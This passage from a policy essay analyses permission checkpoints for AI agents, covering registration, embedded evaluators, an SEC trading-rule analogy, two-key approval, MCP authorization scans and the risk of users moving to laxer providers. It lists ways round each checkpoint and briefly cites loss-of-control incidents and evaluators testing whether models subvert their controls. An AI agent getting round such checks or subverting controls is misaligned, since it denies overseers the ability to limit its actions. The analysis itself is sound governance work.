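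Registration would add legal force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that an agent taking economically significant actions should have to hold a valid registration as an "A-corp", a legal entity through which AI agents would act, and present its credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, as banks check the identity of new customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, and financial services might exclude unregistered agents. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. Blycha and colleagues also want a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. They argue that an organisation's own controls can determine which resources an agent reaches but not the authority under which it acts, which matters once agents from different companies deal with each other.

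Neither proposal has a registrar judge each permission. A registered agent could still have a $10,000 limit that its owner set carelessly, just as a number plate helps the police find a speeding driver but doesn't limit the car's speed. Registration mainly improves the last column of the table. Criminals wouldn't register, and the rule would require paperwork for harmless agents unless the law defined "economically significant" narrowly.

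Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. That technology is ready only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. He found none of the 20 adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. This also limits the state as a gatekeeper, since a government that deploys its own agents would be deciding its own permissions.

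### Outside evaluators without a veto

Independent review advanced most in autumn 2026. On 12 September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

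Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

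OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and separately test its monitoring.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls.
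- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. Keeping customer data from outsiders is easy to justify, but choosing the interviewees is harder to justify because a company might leave out worried employees. Apollo's terms partly address this. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo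 establishes it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the expectations OpenAI set out in September included time to fix findings before publication. This is normal for security flaws, since publishing one early helps attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's approval process is weak.

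The larger limitation for a permission checkpoint is that these agreements concern what evaluators may see and publish. An evaluator who thought OpenAI had given an internal agent reckless access could write about it, but the published terms don't let her refuse that access. Publicity can still change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model couldn't have caught something like the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. Embedded evaluators could at least check whether an internal checkpoint exists and whether anyone is ever refused access.

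Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual audits. These audits can test the checkpoint but can't operate it. A company that makes 1,000 grants a month may have made 12,000 by the time the auditor arrives.

The state can also act after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and a judgment could take years. But if California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to refuse dangerous access, even if no official reviews each grant.

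### A precedent from the stock market

A state can also decide in advance who must do the checking. US regulators did this for automated share trading, where orders come too fast for any official to read.

Only certain members can send orders directly to a stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker. By the late 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's identity and bypass the broker's checks, a practice known as naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. A broker with market access must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks mistaken because of its price, its size or an apparent duplication. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct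 and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't switch them off. The broker must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

In the table's terms, the rule gives control to a party that sees every order, can refuse one in a fraction of a second and answers for its failures. The broker still earns money by approving orders, but it is also responsible for its customers' trades, so a disastrous order threatens its own capital.

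On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to comply, a large broker called Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars because of an incomplete software update. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. On the eighth, a setting that the new software used for something else activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code kept sending orders because it no longer registered that the original ones were complete. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

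Knight had some controls, but in the wrong places. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of two million dollars, but no automatic control linked it to the flow of orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. While engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. A check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it would have caught the fault within moments.

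The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars in its first case under the market access rule. The fine was small compared with Knight's loss, and even the risk of that loss hadn't led management to find the missing control. Knight was trading through its own access, so the company that wanted the orders to go out was also the one checking them. The case shows that a checkpoint can fail despite a legal duty and a strong financial motive to make it work, and that somebody needs to test it by sending it orders it should refuse. It doesn't show that the rule was useless, because Knight lost the money through gaps that the rule required it to close, and nobody counts the disasters that brokers' controls have prevented.

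The analogy with agents holds best for payments. A bank can check the invoice agent's payments as a broker checks a trading program's orders, and it can track the total as well as each payment. The analogy fails in three ways. First, an exchange takes orders only from its members, so every order passes through a point where it can be checked, whereas an agent with a shell and an open network can act on the outside world through thousands of routes. Second, an order consists of a few standard fields, such as the share, price and quantity, while an email or command can mean almost anything, so no numerical limit captures what makes it dangerous. Third, a broker stands to lose its own money, while a model developer or certifier may lose nothing when an agent leaks a customer's files.

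### Requiring two consents

Since no candidate does well on every question, a rule could require two of them to agree before a high-stakes permission takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of two keys supports this, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a version for agents that pass on permissions. An agent may be competent to use a permission without being a good judge of who else should have it, so it would need a separate permission to grant permissions. An outside verifier might also have to approve the transfer.

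Requiring a second reviewer's approval prevents fewer mistakes when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves 20 per cent of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 4 per cent. But suppose both rely on the developer's test report, and in 10 per cent of dangerous cases the report misleads both into approving. To keep an overall error rate of 20 per cent, each must then wrongly approve about 11 per cent of the other cases. If those remaining mistakes are independent, both reviewers approve 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11², or about 11 per cent, of all dangerous requests. The second reviewer still prevents nearly half of the first reviewer's mistakes, compared with 80 per cent if all their mistakes were independent.

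Two reviewers may also work less carefully than one, since each assumes that the other has looked. If that raised each one's error rate from 20 to 45 per cent, the pair would wrongly approve about 20 per cent, the same as one reviewer working alone. Responsibility would be less clear too, because after a failure each could point to the other's approval. The law would have to hold both fully responsible or specify exactly what each is responsible for.

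Requiring two reviewers to approve each request also blocks more harmless ones. If each reviewer independently refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, nearly 10 per cent will be refused. In an emergency, such as an urgent security fix, the second reviewer may be asleep.

Another objection applies to giving a second key to an embedded evaluator, the obvious candidate. If METR approved an agent's access and later published a report on whether that access was safe, it would be judging its own decision. US rules bar a company's financial auditor from making management decisions for it for much the same reason. An outside body with a veto would also face more pressure from the company than one that only writes reports, and might lose its position if it refused too often.

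Requiring two consents still makes sense when the grant could cause severe, irreversible harm and the two parties know different things. For the small firm's higher payment limit, the two parties could be the firm and its bank. The firm knows what it owes, and the bank can see unusual patterns and enforce its own limit, so neither depends on the other's evidence. For an agent that would change the code that trains a developer's next model, one consent could come from the team that wants to use it, but the other should come from people outside that team's chain of command who can inspect the system themselves. If the company employs both groups, an outside evaluator can check the record of refusals without having the power to approve or refuse grants.

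Emergencies need a narrow exception. For example, one party could grant a permission that lasts an hour, and the second party could review it the next day. Otherwise, the permission should not be granted when the two parties disagree, because letting the more senior person decide would make the other's consent unnecessary.

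## Whether open tool standards defeat the checkpoint

The bank can act as a gatekeeper because every payment from the firm's account passes through it. Most of what agents do doesn't pass through any single point like this. Anyone can connect an agent to a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without registering the connection or asking permission. A critic could conclude that a checkpoint can't work, since a gatekeeper can't refuse a connection he doesn't know about.

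### How a connection works

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to replace separate connectors between each application and each service. Connecting 10 applications to 20 services could take 200 private connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs one, for a total of 30.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with that server and no other. If the small firm's bank ran a server, a payment might go like this:

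1. The bookkeeper gives her assistant, the host, the address of the bank's server, and the host creates a client for it.
2. The client sends a request called `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The host adds this list to the model's input. When the model generates a tool call, the client sends it to the server in a message that looks roughly like this:

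```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_payment",
            "arguments": {"payee": "Northway Hosting", "amount": 240}}}
```

4. The server makes the payment and returns the result to the host.

A server can also be a small program on the bookkeeper's own computer. The host starts it and the two exchange text without a network.

According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the company transferred MCP in December 2025 to a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. More than 10,000 public MCP servers were active at the time.

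In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives over 400 million, after a fourfold increase that year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these numbers are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

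### What the specification leaves optional

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026. A remote server that checks its callers should use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to her account at another service without sharing her password. An authorization server handles the login and issues a token, which the client presents with every request. A local server should not use this scheme and instead takes credentials from its environment on the machine.

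Once a server uses tokens, it must accept only those meant for it and reject any that are invalid or expired. If a valid token doesn't cover the requested action, the server should refuse and name the missing permission. The client can then ask the authorization server for a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. Keeping the old permissions prevents an agent from losing access halfway through a job, but it also means that permissions accumulate by design unless the authorization server trims them.

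The safeguards on the host's side are mostly advice. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. It does require hosts to distrust labels describing a tool's behaviour, such as "read-only", unless they trust the server that supplied them.

Zhou and Zhang observe that MCP standardises identity checks and broad permissions, so even with full compliance, the bank itself would have to enforce a finer limit such as "listed suppliers only, up to 300 dollars". In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the new foundation, Tabata (2026) says the July changes clarify established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

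### Why a critic would give up

Writing a connector is easy. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and AI models now do much of the work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study of 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

People can also run a model without any company supervising it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained network, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a skill that worries a closed model's developer in March could be available by July to anyone who can buy or rent the hardware. The estimate describes general ability, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. Ansari notes that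 controls on commercial platforms weaken when people run models on their own machines, and that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, though controls outside it can persist.

No central party sees the connections either. Each client sends its requests to its own server, and if the server is local, the messages never leave the computer.

All of this is true, and it rules out a single office that approves every connection. But a refusal only has to hold at one point along the route, as long as the person who wants the action can't remove that point. A critic who says the checkpoint is unenforceable therefore has to show that no such point exists.

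### What scans of public servers found

The server is one place where access to tools could be refused, but many servers let anyone in. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhou and Zhang who wrote the access-control survey) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these, 41 per cent let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29 per cent required a fixed key or token, and 30 per cent used OAuth.

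Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, July 2026), a study by an independent researcher, confirmed 640 public servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8 per cent had no OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this does not mean that nine in ten were open to everyone. In the larger study by Zhou and colleagues, about 70 per cent of servers had no OAuth, but only 41 per cent had no protection at all.

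Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, and found that 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared by the next scan three days later. Padilla interprets the disappearances as a sign of hurried deployment, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. Either way, a list of approved public servers can go out of date within a week.

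OAuth didn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, some serious enough to let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers left out 316 servers whose strict company controls blocked the tests, and those may well have been among the better protected.

Both studies cover only servers that outsiders can reach. They don't measure how common authentication is on local servers or inside company networks, where an agent may have access to more valuable data.

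### Five places to refuse

A request can pass through up to five places where someone could stop it.

| Place | What it can check | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | Every tool the agent has, and what the user asked for | Use a different host, or write one |
| Company gateway | Calls that cross the company's network | Connect from elsewhere, or use a local tool |
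| Registry | Servers that people have submitted to it | Enter a server's address by hand |
| Authorization server | Who is asking, and for which permissions | Use a password or key that already works |
| Resource | The request itself | Exploit a flaw, or borrow somebody's credentials |

Only the host has a full view of what an agent can do. MCP is designed to keep each server from accessing the whole conversation or the other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means a bank's server can't detect whether the agent requesting a payment has just read a stranger's web page.

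The July specification makes it easier to build a company gateway, a network checkpoint that calls pass through. Each request to a remote server now carries its method and tool name in standard headers, so a gateway can block `send_payment` without reading the rest of the request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's notes on the draft version, servers reject requests whose headers and content don't match. An agent therefore can't get a payment past the gateway by labelling it a search, provided the server follows the rules. A tool's author can also copy chosen inputs into the headers. If the bank did this with the amount, as a whole number of cents, the firm's gateway could block payments above 300 dollars. The specification warns against copying sensitive inputs, because every intermediary on the route can read them.

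A registry is the weakest of the five. The project's MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as an open catalogue in preview, helps people find servers, but nobody needs a listing to run one. Padilla combined eleven sources to find public servers and concluded that no single source covered them adequately. A registry can restrict which servers people use only if a host or gateway refuses servers it doesn't list, as a company might do with its own approved list.

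The authorization server is stronger, because a resource that requires tokens is closed to anyone who can't get one. A company can also connect the authorization server to its staff account system. An administrator then decides centrally which servers each employee's agents can reach, and employees don't have to approve each connection.

The resource owner has the last chance to refuse a request, but may know little about who is making it. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 were go-betweens for another service. A request that reaches the service through such a server appears to come from a familiar program acting for a user, and may carry no sign that an agent started it.

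### Two requests traced through all five

Suppose the small firm uses an agent that runs on a vendor's computers, and the agent sends the bank a request to pay 5,000 dollars. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper's nephew has an open-weight model on his laptop and a 30-line connector he wrote that lets the model read a file there.

| Place | Hosted agent asks for a bank payment | Local agent reads a file through a home-made connector |
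|---|---|---|
| Host | Remains. The vendor can require approval or block the tool | Only the nephew's own script, which he can change |
| Gateway | Remains only if the vendor sends the calls through the firm's gateway | None, because nothing crosses a network |
| Registry | Remains if the vendor allows only listed servers | None, because nobody ever listed the connector |
| Authorization server | Remains. The bank can issue a token that doesn't cover large payments | None, because a local connector doesn't use one |
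| Resource | Remains. The bank can refuse the payment | The operating system checks the file's permissions, but the connector runs as the nephew |

The firm might overestimate its own gateway. The agent's requests travel from the vendor's computers to the bank, so they never pass through a filter in the firm's office. But the two places that belong to the bank don't depend on the vendor or the firm, so the bank could still refuse 5,000 dollars if the firm moved to a laxer product or to its own open-weight agent.

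The bank's limit is less reliable if it applies only to agents, because a local agent that logs in with the bookkeeper's password gets her 10,000-dollar limit instead. A cap on every payer still limits that agent.

No outsider can refuse in the nephew's case, and none needs to if the file is his holiday budget. If it is the firm's customer list, the firm lost its chance to refuse when it let someone copy the list to a laptop it doesn't manage. On a company laptop, an administrator could have run the connector under an account that can't open the list, or blocked unapproved programs.

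Some control returns if the local agent tries to do something with the list. The agent needs a mail provider to email it and a website to publish it. Those services can refuse, though they may not recognise the file as stolen.

### Does a common standard help gatekeepers?

Defenders of MCP can reply to the critic that a shared standard makes agents easier to monitor. When every application had its own connectors, a company that wanted to log its agents' actions had to interpret each format separately. With MCP, one gateway can read the tool name in any request and apply the same rule. The July specification also fixes the names of the fields used for tracing. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a single trace can follow a tool call from the host to the server and on to whatever the server calls next, if each program records it.

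A shared standard also lets outsiders track public tools and their downloads. Using this data, Stein estimated that tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Stein also tracked tools for financial transactions in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Public tools can also give early warning of what AI companies may later offer. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered one in their own products. But download figures don't measure whether anyone used a tool, and the method misses private connectors.

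The defenders are right about organisations that want to supervise their own agents. But the benefit depends on cooperation. A home-made server can leave out the tracing fields, skip the header check or give a tool a harmless name. Even a server that follows the standard can change its list of tools after a reviewer has approved it. The specification recommends notifying clients of such changes, but only clients that have requested notifications receive them. A well-designed gateway would therefore compare the tool descriptions with the approved version and block any tool that had changed.

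Private connectors were no easier for an outsider to police than MCP connectors are. An agent with a shell could already call a bank's web interface without MCP, and it still can. MCP makes it easier for careful and careless people alike to connect agents to tools, but there was no central checkpoint for it to remove.

The companies behind the standard could make it stricter in practice. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the foundation's eight founding "platinum" members. These companies also make widely used hosts. If their hosts refused to connect to remote servers without authentication, many operators of open servers would have to add it or lose most of their users. Browser makers pushed websites towards secure connections in a similar way. Public tools, such as a weather service, would need an exception, and people who write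 their own hosts would be unaffected.

### Which grants a checkpoint can reach

A checkpoint can apply to a grant when the agent needs something that belongs to somebody else and the owner checks every request. Bank payments, company databases and rented computers all fit this description. This holds whichever model the agent runs and whether or not it uses MCP, though a more capable model may be better at finding a flaw in the owner's checks.

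Whoever administers a machine controls access to its files and shell. An employer can restrict what agents do on its own laptops and servers, and a vendor can restrict the agents it hosts. Nobody can impose a checkpoint on a person who runs an open-weight model on her own computer with her own files. Rules for that case would have to target the publication of model weights or the harm itself.

The checkpoint also can't cover resources that their owners have left open, such as the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, or the accounts whose leaked passwords agents used in the summer's security tests.

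Rules about combinations of capabilities, such as Meta's Rule of Two, are the hardest to enforce from outside, because only the host has the full list of an agent's tools and the user may have written the host. A resource owner should therefore assume that any agent asking for access may already be able to read untrusted text and send data out, and set its own limits accordingly.

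## The cost to useful agents and the shift to laxer providers

A checkpoint at one provider covers only the people who stay with that provider. Suppose the invoice agent stops for approval so often that the bookkeeper installs a free agent on her own laptop, gives it her bank password and lets it run. The firm is now in more danger, but the first provider's safety record doesn't reflect this.

Critics can argue against having a checkpoint at all, on the grounds that it makes good agents less useful and that people who want useful agents then move to providers without one, so total risk may rise. This shift depends on the loss of usefulness being large, because few people would switch providers to avoid a small inconvenience.

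### What autonomy is worth

Most of the evidence comes from programming, and most of it measures the value of AI help in general. A permission checkpoint would leave much of that help in place, so what users would lose depends on how much they gain when an agent works with less supervision or wider access.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who had an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Because the assistant couldn't act, a checkpoint on autonomy would not have reduced this benefit.

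Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) reports that companies already using Cursor merged 39 per cent more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that didn't use it. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which is merged when it is added to the main project.) The share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly. Because the Cursor customers already had its other AI features, the 39 per cent is closer to the value of an agent than the 26 per cent is. But it doesn't separate agents whose edits a developer checked one by one from agents that worked alone. The article also appeared on Cursor's own blog, and Cursor benefits from a high figure.

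At another software company, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which compares each developer with others in the same month. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

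He and colleagues recorded when each developer started using Cursor or Claude Code. Either tool can ask before every edit or work alone for long stretches, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from autonomy. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so the result is closer to an upper limit than an average.

The best evidence on autonomy itself comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which measures the effects of three kinds of tool separately. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares those who adopted a tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Its main measure is commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by 36 per cent. Agents supervised by a developer added a further 109 per cent of the starting level, and agents that work alone on an assigned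 task added another 34 per cent, for a total increase of about 180 per cent.

On these figures, agents working alone accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Among the most active quarter of developers, it added only 7 per cent, compared with 105 per cent among the least active. The 34 per cent counts commits that agents wrote, some of which may have replaced work the developers would have done themselves. That would lower the developers' own count, so the total is more reliable than the split. The developers in the sample adopted agents in 2025, and Claude Code's early users gained much more after a stronger model was released that November. Unsupervised work may therefore be worth more now.

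Demirer and colleagues compared the 180 per cent rise in commits with a rise of only 30 per cent in releases, the finished versions that developers publish, and MIT Sloan repeated the comparison in September. But the 30 per cent covers only autocomplete and supervised agents, because the autonomous agents in the study couldn't publish a release. The fair comparison is with the roughly 140 per cent that those two tools added to commits, and nobody has measured how much autonomy adds to finished software.

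GitHub's autonomous agent worked on its own virtual machine and submitted a draft pull request, which a developer could merge or reject. The 34 per cent already includes a form of checkpoint. Developers can therefore get some of the value of autonomy without letting an agent change the main project by itself.

### When approval is the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent. If AI multiplies that input by *A* and nothing else changes, the stage's output rises by a factor of

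[θ*A*⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

If this is right, a checkpoint that slows an agent while it writes code reduces the output of finished software only a little, because code is already plentiful. Output would fall much more if the checkpoint took up more of the reviewers' time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. To restore the old share, people would have had to review about 31 per cent more pull requests.

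Waiting for approval can also take longer than the review itself. An agent that needs approval at one in the morning may sit idle until nine for a decision that takes 30 seconds. Some secure designs also make agents fail some tasks, as CaMeL did on AgentDojo. So the first part of the objection holds for checkpoints that often need a person, but the studies give no reason to expect a large loss from a fixed limit that software enforces.

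### Why users might leave

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restricting AI to advice would not last. One proposal at the time was to build "tool AIs", which would only provide information while people approved and carried out every action. Gwern argued that agents would win because they act faster and more cheaply than systems that wait for people, which gives their users an economic advantage. Agents would also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from, how long to think and when to consult a database or another program.

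Later evidence supports the second reason, since tools and memory do raise models' scores. But many of these gains need few permissions. For example, GPT-6 Astra's gain from better memory on ARC-AGI-3 needed no new permissions. A checkpoint could allow search, notes and a sealed test machine while still examining access to a bank account. Trading programs already combine speed with firm limits of this kind.

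The economic reason is harder to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, likewise argues that today's companies build agents because users want them. If Gwern is right, people will keep asking for whichever permissions still save them time.

OpenClaw is an example of that demand. The programmer Peter Steinberger first published this free, open-source agent under another name in November 2025. Users instruct it through messaging apps, and it can handle their email and calendars and control their home devices. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 installations reachable from the public internet on 31 January 2026. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the user's own machine, and its instructions recommend an encrypted connection for remote use, so thousands of people had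 set aside a safe default within weeks. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* observed more than 30,000 exposed installations between 27 January and 8 February, and noted that even OpenClaw's creator warns that it isn't safe for everyone.

According to DevContentOps' *Agents Unleashed* (2026), OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among others. A laxer provider can therefore run the same model as a strict one, and the permission settings in Claude Code don't apply to Claude when it runs inside OpenClaw. Anthropic could impose conditions on customers who use its models this way, but some could switch to running an open-weight model on their own computers.

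OpenClaw shows that a popular alternative to stricter agents can appear quickly and that its early versions can be insecure. *Agents Unleashed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that badly configured installations exposed users' access keys and that malicious add-ons proliferated. Some exposed installations may have contained nothing of value. OpenClaw doesn't show that checkpoints cause people to switch, because many of its users may never have used a stricter agent.

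### A pledge that competition undid

Developers, like users, respond to competition. For example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the pledge had applied if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic used this displacement argument to explain why it abandoned a strict rule it had accepted. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

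In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but objects that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of firm barriers. Anthropic also benefits from concluding that it should keep going, so its reasoning isn't independent evidence that pausing would have raised total risk.

The pledge concerned whole models, and a pause could have pushed Anthropic out of the leading group of developers. Refusing one agent access to one server is a much smaller sacrifice. But the same pressure applies to checkpoints on internal agents, because a developer that lets its agents change training code without review may do research faster. A company that adopts a checkpoint alone will keep it only as long as it is willing to accept that disadvantage. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing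 development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the advantage of being lax, but only in the countries that enforced it.

### How many users can leave before risk rises

Let *r0* be the expected harm per user without a checkpoint, *rg* the harm with one, and *rl* the harm at a laxer provider. If a share *d* of users move to the laxer provider, the average harm becomes

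(1 − *d*) × *rg* + *d* × *rl*

The checkpoint lowers total risk only if this is less than *r0*. Rearranging gives

*d* < (*r0* − *rg*) / (*rl* − *rg*)

Suppose the expected loss per user is 10 dollars a year without a checkpoint, 4 dollars with one and 20 dollars at a laxer provider. The checkpoint reduces the average loss only if fewer than 37.5 per cent of users (6/16) leave for the laxer provider. The average loss falls to 7.20 dollars if 20 per cent leave, but rises to 12 dollars if half do.

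| What changes | *r0* | *rg* | *rl* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 20 | 37.5% |
| The checkpoint stops little harm | 10 | 8 | 20 | 17% |
| The checkpoint stops all harm | 10 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| The laxer provider is much more dangerous | 10 | 4 | 40 | 17% |
| The laxer provider is slightly more dangerous | 10 | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| The laxer provider is as safe as the original product was | 10 | 4 | 10 | 100% |

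Even a perfect checkpoint increases total risk if the share of users who move to a laxer provider exceeds *r0*/*rl*, the ratio of the original product's risk to the alternative's. If the alternative is ten times as dangerous, losing a tenth of users cancels the whole benefit.

The worst kind of checkpoint annoys users and stops little harm. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers refused about 14 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent. If harm fell in the same proportions, *rg* would be 8.6 with human approval and 1.1 with the automated reviewer, and the break-even shares would be about 12 and 47 per cent respectively. Human approval would also interrupt users more often, so it would probably drive more of them away.

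The formula assumes that the people who leave carry average risk, but those who need the widest permissions have the strongest reason to go. Suppose that ten of 100 users run powerful agents with an expected loss of 55 dollars each, and the other 90 have an expected loss of 5 dollars each. The average is still 10 dollars. The checkpoint again cuts each user's risk by 60 per cent, and the laxer provider doubles it. The average rises to 12.80 dollars if only the ten heavy users leave, but falls to 4.80 dollars if ten light users leave instead.

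Researchers have measured parts of some of these inputs:

- For *r0*, there are incident reports, but they rarely say how many agents ran without trouble. The rates from the summer's security tests come from agents with weakened safeguards, so they don't describe ordinary customers.
- For the ratio of *rg* to *r0*, there are laboratory results on particular dangers. Progent's reduction in successful prompt injections is one example, but nobody has shown that actual losses fall by the same proportion.
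- For *rl*, Censys and Bitsight counted exposed installations, not the losses of the people who ran them.
- For *d*, none of these studies has a figure.

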